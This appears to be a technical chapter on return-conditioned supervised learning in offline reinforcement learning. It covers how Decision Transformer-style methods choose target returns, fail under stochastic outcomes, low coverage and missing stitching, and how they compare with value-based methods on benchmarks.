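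All these rules choose one number for the whole episode, although the best reachable return can depend on where the agent is. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze. One recorded path leaves the start, passes a junction and never finds the goal, so its return is 0. Another begins elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. If the user asks for 0, the agent gets to the junction with a target of 0 and follows the failed path. If the user asks for 1, no recorded path from the start earned that return, and the agent may walk into a bomb.

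### Estimating the best return from each state

Reinformer predicts a new target return at every step. Its transformer reads the state, predicts a high return, then predicts the action given both. The program does not subtract rewards from the target. In the maze, the model should predict 0 at the start and 1 at the junction, which leads it onto the successful path.

The prediction comes from *expectile regression*, a lopsided version of squared error. If g is the recorded return-to-go and ĝ the prediction, the loss is

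L = |m − 1(g < ĝ)| · (g − ĝ)²

where 1(g < ĝ) equals 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At m = 0.5 both kinds of error cost the same, and the best prediction is the mean. At m = 0.99 a prediction that is too low costs 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. For the 1,000 belt-and-lift episodes, the loss is smallest at 3.4 for m = 0.5, at 6.6 for m = 0.9 and at 9.5 for m = 0.99. As m approaches 1 the prediction approaches 10, the highest return in the log, but never passes it.

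Zhuang and colleagues compared Reinformer's predicted targets with starting the same network at the dataset's highest return. The predicted targets improved the score by 19 per cent on two small AntMaze datasets and by 70 per cent on two medium ones, where no recorded path runs from start to goal. Raising m to 0.999 made the model overestimate returns and could lower its performance.

Reinformer's absolute scores on the medium mazes remained low, at 13.2 and 10.6, compared with 78.5 and 83.5 for Implicit Q-Learning. Reinformer predicts only returns that recorded trajectories earned from a state, so it misses returns that would require combining trajectories. In the three-episode log, the return labels at the dock were 2 and −1, so Reinformer would predict about 2 and take the parcel, but Q-learning found the return of 4 available by driving to the crate. The toy maze avoids this problem because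 the only recorded route out of the start leads to the junction.

### Sampling likely but high returns

A model can also predict a distribution of returns and draw a target from its upper part. Chen and colleagues tried an early version on a shortest-path problem. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a 20-node graph, then multiplied its predicted return probabilities by a factor that strongly favoured short paths. The resulting paths were close to optimal, and 15.8 per cent combined pieces of different walks.

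Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used the idea to play 41 Atari games with one network, where setting a target by hand for each game would be laborious. At each step the program draws a return R with a probability proportional to

P(R) · exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where P(R) is the model's own prediction. With κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, every extra 12 points multiplies a return's weight by about 2.7. Suppose the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 20 per cent and a return of 56 a probability of 2 per cent. The bonus makes 56 about twice as likely to be drawn as 20. A return that the model considers almost impossible stays unlikely despite its bonus.

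The network reached 126 per cent of human performance, although its training data averaged 101 per cent. It beat a behaviour-cloning transformer in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues trained it only once because of the cost, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The bonus uses the same range of returns for every game, although the returns in some games' data never come near 100. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, showed that in some games the sampler could choose targets between 60 and 100 that no recorded episode had reached. They replaced the bonus with the share of episodes at each return level that came from the last tenth of the original agent's training. They also blended the model's predictions with the actual distribution of returns when the two disagreed.

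The average human-normalised score over 39 games rose from 1.35 to 1.73 without retraining. Using only the data-based bonus gave 1.61 and using only the blending gave 1.37, so most of the gain came from the bonus, which keeps targets within each game's own range. The score rose by more than 10 per cent in 14 games and fell by more than 10 per cent in 4.

### Training the policy to tolerate high targets

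Nguyen and colleagues changed the training, rather than the target, so that a high target return does less harm. Their method, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, samples high-return trajectories more often but keeps the others in the data. For RvS, it also adds a penalty. The method takes each trajectory in the top 5 per cent, raises its returns by a random amount large enough to bring the initial return to at least the dataset's maximum, and trains the network to predict the same recorded actions. The network learns to act as in the best trajectories when the target is too high.

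With the expert's return as the target throughout, the RvS average over nine locomotion datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the two HalfCheetah datasets where plain RvS had collapsed, with new scores of 42.2 and 40.4. Reweighting the trajectories without the penalty did not prevent the collapse when the target exceeded the maximum return in the data. DT was already stable and gained less from the reweighting, rising from 66.7 to 71.9. Conservative Q-Learning still averaged higher, at 80.6. The penalty also discourages extrapolation that might have achieved higher returns than those in the data.

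Yang and Zhang regularise the policy across the whole range of targets. During training, their method shifts the target up or down and penalises the network if a critic's value for the predicted action does not move in the same direction. This improves control over the return, but it brings back the bootstrapped value function that RCSL was meant to avoid.

### Tuning the target by trial runs

The easiest way to find a good target is to try several and keep the best, but each trial requires interacting with the environment. The same objection applies to choosing the percentage for top-% cloning this way. Emmons and colleagues tuned RvS's target for each environment, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the offline setting.

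Testing 20 targets with 30 episodes each, at up to 1,000 steps per episode, takes up to 600,000 steps of interaction, three times the 200,000 that Zheng and colleagues allowed for their entire online training phase. Picking the best of 20 noisy averages also overstates performance, for the same reason that taking the maximum of noisy value estimates does.

A method can be called purely offline only if a rule sets the target return from the logged data before the policy runs. If the builder instead tunes the target by trying values in the environment, the method should be described as offline training with online selection. The results should then include the number of environment steps used in those trials, and the final score should come from new episodes.

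### The plot to draw

If trial runs are acceptable, a practitioner should plot the achieved return against the target before trusting the policy. The targets should run from the low end of the data to well past its maximum, with at least 30 episodes per target and several training runs. It helps to add a diagonal line where achieved and target returns are equal, and a vertical line at the highest return in the dataset. A histogram of the dataset's returns underneath shows how much data supports each part of the curve.

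| Shape of the curve | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the diagonal, then levels off near the data's maximum | The network uses the return and falls back on good behaviour beyond the data | Use a target at or somewhat above the maximum |
| Flat everywhere | The network ignores the return, or the data contain only one level of performance | Compare with plain cloning; change how the return enters the network |
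| Rises, then drops past the maximum | Unseen targets distort the actions | Cap the target or regularise for high ones |
| Jumps between a few levels | The data come from a few distinct policies | Ask only for returns those policies achieve |
| Rises, but stays far below the diagonal at high targets | High returns in the data depended partly on luck, or the behaviour policy rarely chose the good actions | Check the environment and the data before changing the network |

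A curve can sit far from the diagonal even when training has worked perfectly. In the belt-and-lift example, a policy that reproduced the log's conditional probabilities exactly would earn 3.05 on average with a target of 0, 3.34 with a target of 5, and 4.92 with a target of 10. No target or network size closes that gap, because it comes from the randomness of the outcomes and how rarely the lift appears in the log.

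## Checking whether the environment and the data suit the method

RCSL can fail even with perfect training if outcomes depend on luck, if the data contains too few good examples, or if the good steps lie in different trajectories. The first two problems kept the belt-and-lift policy short of its target. All three are properties of the environment and the data, so a builder can check for them before training a network.

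### Returns earned by luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba) uses a gambling environment with one-step episodes. The agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or try one of two gambles. The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The riskier one averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The behaviour policy chose each action a third of the time.

A log of 300 such episodes would contain about 100 of each action. About 150 episodes would have a return of 1, 100 from the certain reward and 50 from lucky gambles. A policy trained on this log and given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time. It earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, although it could earn 1 every time by always taking the certain reward.

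More data would not help, because the 50 episodes in which the same gamble lost have a different return label and so don't affect what the network predicts for a target of 1. Paster and colleagues tested this kind of policy on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, and it did not improve when they increased the training data from 5 per cent of their log to all 5 million frames.

Taking the most probable action instead of sampling would fix the policy in the gambling example, but not in general. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a certain reward slightly below 1 and a gamble that rarely pays 1 and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose the certain reward is 0.9 and the gamble pays 1 a tenth of the time. Every episode that returned 1 came from the gamble, so a policy with a target of 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. Lowering the target to 0.9 solves the problem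 here, but the user has to know to choose 0.9.

These failures rarely show up in published comparisons because most researchers use simulated robots and Atari games that are deterministic or nearly so, unlike driving, conversation and games against other players.

### Which targets a policy can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues call a goal *consistently achievable* if a policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. They prove that, with unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history, a goal z that occurs in the data is consistently achievable if and only if

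p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Here I(τ) is the label of trajectory τ, which in ordinary RCSL is its return. The left side is the probability of reaching state sₜ after a given history. The right side is the same probability among only trajectories with label z. If the two are equal, the label contains no information about how the environment happened to respond to the agent's actions.

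The gambling example breaks this condition. The milder gamble wins half the time overall, but it always wins in episodes with a return of 1. In a deterministic environment, the condition always holds because the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows.

An earlier draft of Paster and colleagues' proof covered policies that see only the current state. They restricted the guarantee to policies with memory after another group found a counterexample. In Paster and colleagues' experiments, policies without memory still worked well.

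### Replacing returns with averages

ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations) builds labels that do not depend on the environment's randomness. It groups trajectories so that each group contains lucky and unlucky outcomes in the proportions the environment produces, then labels every trajectory with its group's average return. In the gambling environment, the right groups are the three actions, and their labels are 1, −2.5 and −5. Only the action with a certain reward is labelled 1, so a policy given 1 as its target never gambles.

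In larger environments, ESPER has to learn the groups, which it does with several networks. A clustering network reads a trajectory and assigns it to one of a fixed number of clusters. A second network predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history and the cluster. The clustering network's loss is

L = −β_act log p(aₜ | sₜ, I) + β_adv log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, I)

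The first term is small when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, so minimising it separates trajectories produced by different behaviour. The second is small when the cluster makes the next state hard to predict, so minimising it helps to keep luck out of the clusters. The β factors weight the two terms. Without the first term, the clustering network could minimise its loss by putting every trajectory in one cluster.

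After clustering, ESPER trains another network to predict each cluster's average return from each step onwards. It then trains an ordinary DT with these averages in place of the returns-to-go.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with DT and CQL on three tasks in which the best possible average return is 1. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half the data comes from an agent that stacks its pieces there. In 2048, the agent scores 1 if it builds a tile worth 128.

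| Task | DT | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

DT's gambling score varied by 0.24 between three training runs, so it is consistent with the calculated −0.17. CQL solves that task without any special treatment because it estimates the average outcome of each action, and the gambles have poor averages. DT's Connect Four score is doubtful because the same paper's text gives it as no more than 0.2, and a version with a plain feedforward network scored 0.24. If the lower figures are right, CQL beat return-conditioning on all three tasks. ESPER was at least as good as both in every case.

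ESPER seems to lose little performance when the environment is deterministic, since each trajectory can then have its own cluster, whose average return is that trajectory's return. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, it averaged 64.2, compared with 62.7 for DT. But it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Paster and colleagues tuned the main settings separately for each environment with a grid search, which an offline user without a simulator may be unable to do.

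### How coverage limits the target

Luck matters more when few trajectories reach the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 1, which applies to unlimited data and to rewards between 0 and 1:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α_f + 2) H²

- f(s) is the target return in state s, and E[f(s₁)] is its average over the initial states.
- J(π_f) is the average return that the policy achieves with those targets.
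- ε measures randomness. In every state and for every action, the reward and next state match a fixed outcome except with probability at most ε.
- α_f is the return coverage. From every initial state, the data reach the target return with at least this probability.
- H is the number of steps in an episode.

The theorem also assumes that the program subtracts each reward from the target, as DT does.

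If an episode has 10 steps, one step in a thousand goes differently from usual and 10 per cent of the data reach the target, the achieved return is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 below the target. The highest possible return is 10, so this guarantee is useful. If only 1 per cent of the data reach the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which is useless because it exceeds the highest possible return.

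In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and the policy achieves exactly the requested return if α_f is above zero. If the user also requests the best possible return from each initial state, the policy is optimal. The initial state can still be random.

Policies may do much better in practice than this worst-case bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it cannot be tightened by more than a constant factor. One of their examples has a single state and two actions, and no target return produces the optimal policy. With ε set to 0.1, the good action gives a reward of 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and the bad action in 10 per cent; otherwise the reward is 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action only 10 per cent of the time.

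| Per 100 episodes | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 10 | 90 |
| Return of 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Return of 0 | 1 | 81 |

Half of the episodes with a return of 1 used the good action, so with a target of 1 the policy chooses it half the time and earns 0.5 on average. With a target of 0 it chooses the good action about 1% of the time and earns 0.11. No other returns occur in the data. Always taking the good action would earn 0.9.

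Conditioning did improve on the behaviour policy, which earned 0.18. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures blamed on luck to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used to judge the policy. When the two agree, conditioning on success improves cautiously on the behaviour policy, and the risk is that the improvement is too small. They agree in the one-state example, because an action that returns 1 more often also has the higher average return, but not in the gambling example, because conditioning on a return of exactly 1 ignores the losses an action usually brings.

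### What limited data add

Theorem 1 describes the policy that unlimited data would produce. Theorem 2 bounds how far a network trained on a real log falls short of that policy:

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C_f / α_f) H² √(2L(π̂))

Here π̂ is the trained network, and L(π̂) measures how far its action probabilities are from the true conditional ones, averaged over the data. C_f limits how much more often the conditioned policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. The coverage α_f must now hold in every state, not just the initial ones.

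With some further assumptions, the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of trajectories, apart from any error that remains because the network cannot represent the right policy. Halving the rest of the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data. Since α_f is in the bound's denominator, a target return that the trajectories reach half as often needs 16 times as much data for the same guarantee.

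### When useful targets are astronomically rare

Even in a deterministic environment, the method can need an impossibly large dataset. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action of each episode leads to a good branch or a worse one. On the good branch, one action earns 1 per step, but the behaviour policy picks it only 10 per cent of the time. On the worse branch, one action earns 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy picks it half the time. On either branch, any other action ends the rewards.

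Suppose an episode has 20 steps. The good branch can earn up to 19 and the worse branch up to 9.5. But a return of 3 on the good branch takes three one-in-ten choices in a row, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. On the worse branch it takes six fifty-fifty choices in a row, which happens once in 64. Most episodes with a return of 3 therefore came from the worse branch, and a policy given a target of 3 will usually choose that branch. The same is true of every positive whole-number return that both branches can produce.

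Only a return of 10 or more identifies the good branch. Reaching it requires at least ten one-in-ten choices in a row, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10 billion. In general, the data needs about 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps, so every two extra steps multiply the number of episodes by ten. A typical D4RL dataset of a million steps would hold only 50,000 episodes of 20 steps.

A value-based method needs data on each action in each state, but it doesn't need a complete good episode. With four states and two actions, this environment has eight state-action pairs. Even the rarest, which earns 1 on the good branch, should appear in about one episode in twenty, so a few hundred episodes would be plenty for tabular Q-learning. The Bellman update then combines the single steps into the full return.

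The comparison is less one-sided for neural networks. Bounds for value-based methods do not require a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target, and they do not contain α_f. But they do assume that the network can represent the result of any Bellman update, and this assumption is harder to interpret than those of supervised learning. The bounds also give little information about whether training will be stable.

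### The same data with three reward functions

The theory does not account for a network's ability to generalise from common returns to rare ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this ability in a simulation of a small mass moving around a plane with a goal region at its centre. They generated 100 trajectories of 400 steps with a random walk that drifted towards the top right, then labelled them with three reward functions.

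| Reward | Definition | RCSL's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of fire | 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Never learned to earn a positive return |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Struggled, for similar reasons |
| Dense | 1 in the goal, falling gradually with distance | Performed well, though not as well as IQL |

The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal probably spent more time in the ring and finished with a negative return. Good returns were possible, but the log contained almost none. The dense reward made nearly every trajectory's return informative, because even a walk that missed the goal scored more if it passed close to it. DT did poorly on the point-mass tasks even after Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six target returns.

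The random walk was the same in all three cases, so the log covered the plane about equally well each time. A practitioner who checks only how many states the data visit would miss this problem.

RCSL does better than value-based methods when the dataset is small but good. On D4RL's human demonstrations of the pen task, DT beat IQL, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. The value-based methods recovered when the data came from an expert and contained 5,000 trajectories.

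### Good steps in different trajectories

Q-learning could stitch the warehouse robot's drive in one episode together with a crate pick-up from another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar case to test whether RCSL could do the same with unlimited data.

The example has three states, and each episode lasts two steps. In some trajectories, the agent starts in state A and chooses either action with equal probability. One action leads to state C, where the agent then always takes a bad action, so all of these trajectories return 0. In other trajectories, the agent starts in state B, goes to C, and takes the good action there for a reward of 1. From A, the best plan is to go to C and take the good action.

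With a target of 1 at A, the conditional probabilities are undefined, because no trajectory from A returned 1. With a target of 0, the policy reaches C half the time. It has received no reward by then, so the target is still 0, and the policy takes the bad action and never gets a reward. Switching the target to 1 at C would make the policy succeed half the time, but the usual rule of subtracting rewards from the target would not do this. Even with the switch, DT could fail, because its input includes the earlier steps and no trajectory that went from A to C took the good action.

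Networks sometimes do better than the theory predicts, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran the experiment with the point mass. Some trajectories in the data moved up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, which uses only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods, while DT failed completely. After they added trajectories that went right from the start, RvS failed too. In the easier version, it had followed the most common behaviour until it reached a state where the return label indicated the way to the goal. TD3+BC also did poorly on the harder version.

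### The AntMaze results

On D4RL's ant mazes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the value-based methods did much better than RCSL. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, report scores that fall sharply as the maze grows. They compared DT with two versions of their own method, R²CSL, which changes how the policy gets its target.

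| Dataset | DT | R²CSL with DT | R²CSL with a value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 59.2 | 72.8 | 97.8 |
| Small maze, varied starts and goals | 53.0 | 63.2 | 84.6 |
| Medium maze | 0.0 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Medium maze, varied starts and goals | 0.0 | 2.4 | 50.2 |

*QHyer* (2026) illustrates the failure with a plot of the ant's path through a medium maze. DT headed towards the wrong corner, while IQL's learned values let it join segments from different regions.

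Liu and colleagues also explain why subtracting rewards from the target limits Decision Transformer. In a deterministic environment, a target that stays within the data and is reduced by each reward received always matches some recorded trajectory, so the policy can't outperform the best trajectory in the data.

R²CSL drops the subtraction and instead uses, at every step, the highest return-to-go in the log from the current state. Reinformer is similar, but Liu and colleagues prove that R²CSL's policy is at least as good as any that follows the subtraction rule. They also show that the estimate of the highest return-to-go depends on coverage. They varied a setting that controls how far this estimate leans towards high returns. In a simulated maze where 10 per cent of the trajectories reached the goal, the policy stitched them to the others at a setting of 0.95 but not at 0.85. When only 1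 per cent reached the goal, it succeeded at 0.99 but not at 0.90.

On the warehouse robot's log, this rule would still choose the parcel, as Reinformer would. To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose changing the labels before training. Each step's new label is its reward plus the larger of the best label in the log from the next state and the new label of the next step in the same trajectory. The best label in the aisle is 5, so the label for driving there rises from −1 to −1 + 5 = 4, which is now the highest label at the dock.

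One pass is enough for the robot. For longer tasks, Liu and colleagues prove that H − 1 passes recover the best policy that the data cover, as long as the environment is deterministic. The relabelling resembles the Bellman update, but it takes the maximum over labels in the log and never estimates the value of an action missing from the log. A learned critic can provide similar labels, and *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds value maximisation to supervised training for the same purpose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address luck and its policy can be far from optimal in a random environment.

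### Whether more data or larger networks help

In a continuous environment, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so a network can only stitch by treating similar states as equivalent. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes stitching as a problem of generalisation. If several policies collected the data, some states and goals may never occur in the same trajectory, however much data those policies produce. A conditioned policy has to act correctly on these pairs after seeing the state and the goal only in separate trajectories, and ordinary supervised learning does not guarantee that.

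Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used to test policies on D4RL's mazes already appear together in the data. A good score on these mazes, such as the one RvS achieved when conditioned on goals, therefore does not show that a method can stitch together parts of different trajectories. They built new maze datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region and the regions overlapped slightly. Decision Transformer (DT) and RvS both struggled to reach goals outside the region where they started. On the simpler mazes, ten times as much data improved DT very little, and adding layers had no effect.

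*Temporal data augmentation* worked better. It takes a training example with a state, an action and a goal, finds a state close to that goal in another trajectory, and replaces the goal with one that the second trajectory reached later. If one trajectory goes from the dock to the aisle and another from the aisle to the exit, the first now also provides an example of how to set off for the exit. This improved both RvS and DT on five of six maze tasks.

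The same idea can work for returns. In a simulated room with two keys, each worth 1, one policy always collected one key and a second policy always collected the other. The test used a target return of 2, which no trajectory had achieved. This was one of the image-based tasks, and augmentation helped on most of them. But augmentation relies on a measure of distance between states, and similar images do not always show places that are close together.

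Some apparent stitching is accidental. In a five-state example, 3 of 10 Decision Transformer training runs found the right path for an unseen combination of state and goal. Those networks ignored the goal and always took the same action in the starting state, which happened to be correct. The other seven ignored the state. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the right action depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

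Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, are more optimistic about larger networks. They trained critics on a task of moving boxes around a small grid, using either bootstrapping or complete recorded outcomes. A deep Q-network trained with bootstrapping handled a single box almost perfectly on unseen combinations of start and goal, but its success fell to zero with four boxes. When the test involved only familiar states, critics trained on complete outcomes could also stitch. Larger critics had a smaller gap between training and test performance with either training method.

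These results are consistent with the finding that more layers failed to help DT, because Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained critics rather than return-conditioned policies, using 500 million steps collected online on a simple grid. An offline user doesn't have that extra interaction or any assurance that the policy will stay in familiar states. In August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described stitching as DT's central limitation.

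### A checklist for a dataset

A builder can run the following checks before training a policy, using the log and, where possible, a simulator.

1. Replay some recorded action sequences from their original starting states and compare the returns. Large differences mean that the labels contain luck. Without a simulator, train two small models to predict the next state and reward from the history and action, and give one of them the return as well. If the return clearly improves predictions on held-out episodes, luck is a likely cause, although a poorly trained model could produce the same result. Average-based labels such as ESPER's, or a value-based method, are then safer.

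2. Choose a target and count the episodes that reached it from each type of starting state. If 5 episodes in 1,000 did so, α_f is 0.005 and the network has five examples to learn from. If there were none, any success will depend on extrapolation. Repeat the count at important later decisions, because Theorem 2 requires coverage there too.

3. Check whether low coverage comes from the reward function. A penalty near the goal or a reward given only at the goal can hide useful behaviour. A more gradual reward may fix this without new data, but it must not change which policy is best.

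4. Decide whether the best return in the log, ignoring lucky episodes, would be good enough. If it would, the task does not require stitching and RCSL is a reasonable choice.

5. If the best return is too low, group similar states and check whether trajectories from the usual starting states enter groups that successful trajectories also pass through. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), which stitches robot demonstrations, requires each connection to be useful and physically feasible. Two states with the robot in the same place may not connect if it is moving in opposite directions. Where feasible overlaps exist, use relabelling, augmentation or a value-based method. Where there are none, collect more data.

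6. If a supervised policy does appear to stitch, retrain it with several random seeds and test it on other combinations of start and goal. Three successful runs out of ten may only mean that some networks learned a lucky shortcut.

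## Comparing stability and scores with value-based training

If a dataset passes these checks, the usual reason to choose RCSL over a value-based method is that it trains more stably. "Stable" can mean five things, and a method can be stable in some of these senses but not others.

| Property | RCSL | Value-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression target | The label is the recorded action, which never changes | The label changes whenever the value network changes |
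| No bootstrapping | An error in one prediction never enters another label | An error in one estimate spreads to earlier states |
| Few sensitive settings | The target return, plus the usual supervised ones | Also the strength of the constraint on values or actions |
| Little variation between runs | Plausible, since the loss is fixed | Doubtful, since small differences can feed back |
| A loss worth watching | Held-out loss shows how well the policy fits the data | The Bellman error can be low when the values are wrong |

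The fixed target and the absence of bootstrapping follow from how RCSL works. The other three properties have to be tested empirically, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### The loss and the settings

If RCSL's loss on held-out trajectories rises while its training loss falls, the network is overfitting by memorising recorded actions. Value-based methods have no equally clear signal, and Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. According to Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, standard offline algorithms rarely validate, and instead perform a fixed number of updates and return the final policy. Su and colleagues set aside 50,000 environment steps to test the policy at intervals during offline training and kept the best version, which someone with only logged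 data cannot do.

The supervised loss cannot rank two reasonable policies, though, as Emmons and colleagues' kitchen tests showed.

RCSL also needs tuning. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared six algorithms on D4RL, they tuned one main setting for most of them, trying three or four values and reporting the best. They tuned the target return for both RCSL methods, the balance between value and imitation for TD3+BC, and the asymmetry of the regression for IQL. DT's other settings seem to matter less in locomotion, where a longer context or more attention heads did not help.

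All such tuning uses trial runs, which published comparisons seldom count. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) measured how much these runs matter. For each algorithm, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from its published range. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and can test them only one episode at a time.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. Suppose policy A always returns 60, while policy B returns 100 a fifth of the time and 45 otherwise, averaging 56. A user who runs each policy for one episode will wrongly prefer B 20 per cent of the time. With five policies like B, the chance that at least one beats A is 67 per cent. On Hopper's medium data, Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of such "distractor" policies trained with ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC that applies the imitation penalty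 to the critic as well as the actor. A user who tunes a target return by running one episode per candidate value faces the same risk.

### Variation between runs

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) ran the main controlled comparison in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They trained DT, CQL and plain cloning on the same data, with five runs for each combination. They used D4RL locomotion and Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The robot-arm figures below are success rates for lifting a cube and moving a can, with data from a partly trained SAC agent. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

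| Task and reward | DT | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, reward at every step | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |
| Locomotion, reward at the end | 76.6 ± 1.0 | 40.8 ± 7.9 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |
| Robot arm, dense reward | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 35.2 ± 3.7 | 57.2 ± 6.0 |
| Robot arm, sparse reward | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 30.0 ± 6.6 | 57.2 ± 6.0 |

CQL's runs varied far more than DT's when rewards were sparse, but less than DT's in locomotion with a reward at every step. So whether RCSL varies less depends on how sparse the reward is.

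DT's low variation did not fully replicate either. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the locomotion experiment with the reward at the end, using the same settings. DT's average was similar, at 75.4, but its standard deviation was 6.1, close to CQL's. The two groups may have calculated the variation differently, and an estimate from five runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

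The clearest support for DT comes from experiments with Ant, a four-legged walking robot. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) compares DT, CQL and IQL on four D4RL Ant datasets, each with dense and sparse rewards, using four runs per combination. The standard deviations averaged 4.1 for DT, 11.7 for CQL and 10.4 for IQL. Lower variation matters to an offline user, who deploys the result of one training run and may never learn that the run was unlucky.

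### When the reward arrives at the end

Bhargava and colleagues conclude that DT is the best choice when rewards are sparse. They made locomotion rewards sparse by moving each episode's total reward to its last step, as Chen and colleagues had done in Hopper. DT's labels still show which episodes went well, while CQL has to carry the reward back through as many as 999 steps.

This change further disadvantages CQL, because the final reward now depends on everything the robot did, and a critic given only the current state cannot predict it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and add a maze task where the sparse reward depends only on the current state. CQL scored 19.9 there and DT 6.7, but that task also requires stitching, so it does not isolate the effect of sparse rewards. Late rewards cannot explain the robot-arm results, since CQL did nearly as badly there with dense rewards.

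Omori and colleagues questioned DT's lead by adding top-% cloning to the comparison. They argue that if the only reward comes at the end, the return label does little more than mark each trajectory as good or bad, which a filter can do before training. They trained a small feedforward network on the best 10 per cent of trajectories for locomotion and on only the successful ones for the robot arm.

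The clone averaged 78.2 in locomotion, against DT's 75.4, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. Nearly all of the average lead came from Hopper's medium-replay data (93.5 against 71.6). On the robot arm, the clone succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against DT's 86 per cent. These results are closer to a tie than a win for cloning, but the clone had half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

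The Ant results show how much the form of the reward can change the ranking. For the sparse version, Caunhye and Jeewa gave a reward of 1 to the 25 per cent of trajectories with the highest returns and 0 to the rest.

| Ant dataset | DT, sparse | CQL, sparse | IQL, sparse | DT, dense | CQL, dense | IQL, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Medium-replay | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
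| Medium-expert | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |
| Expert | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 |
| Average | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |

With dense rewards, IQL had the highest average and DT the lowest. Caunhye and Jeewa report that DT was less sensitive to reward density than the other methods, and its averages with dense and sparse rewards are close. On individual datasets, however, DT's score changed by 13.9 points on average when the rewards changed, compared with 8.5 for CQL and 27.3 for IQL. DT gained 30 points on the medium-expert data when a single success reward replaced the dense rewards, possibly because 1 is an obvious target with sparse rewards, whereas a dense target has to be guessed.

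### The quality and source of the data

Bhargava and colleagues also ranked the locomotion trajectories by return and trained each method on the best X per cent, using dense rewards. CQL reached its highest score with about 5 per cent of the data, while DT needed about 20 per cent. As they added worse trajectories, CQL's score sometimes fell but DT's never did. RCSL was more stable in this respect because the return label lets the network distinguish good behaviour from bad.

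They then doubled the size of each dataset by adding random behaviour. DT and CQL both lost less than 10 per cent of their scores on average, but the change in CQL's score varied widely across datasets. CQL lost almost all of its score on human demonstrations of lifting a cube, while its score nearly doubled on the can task.

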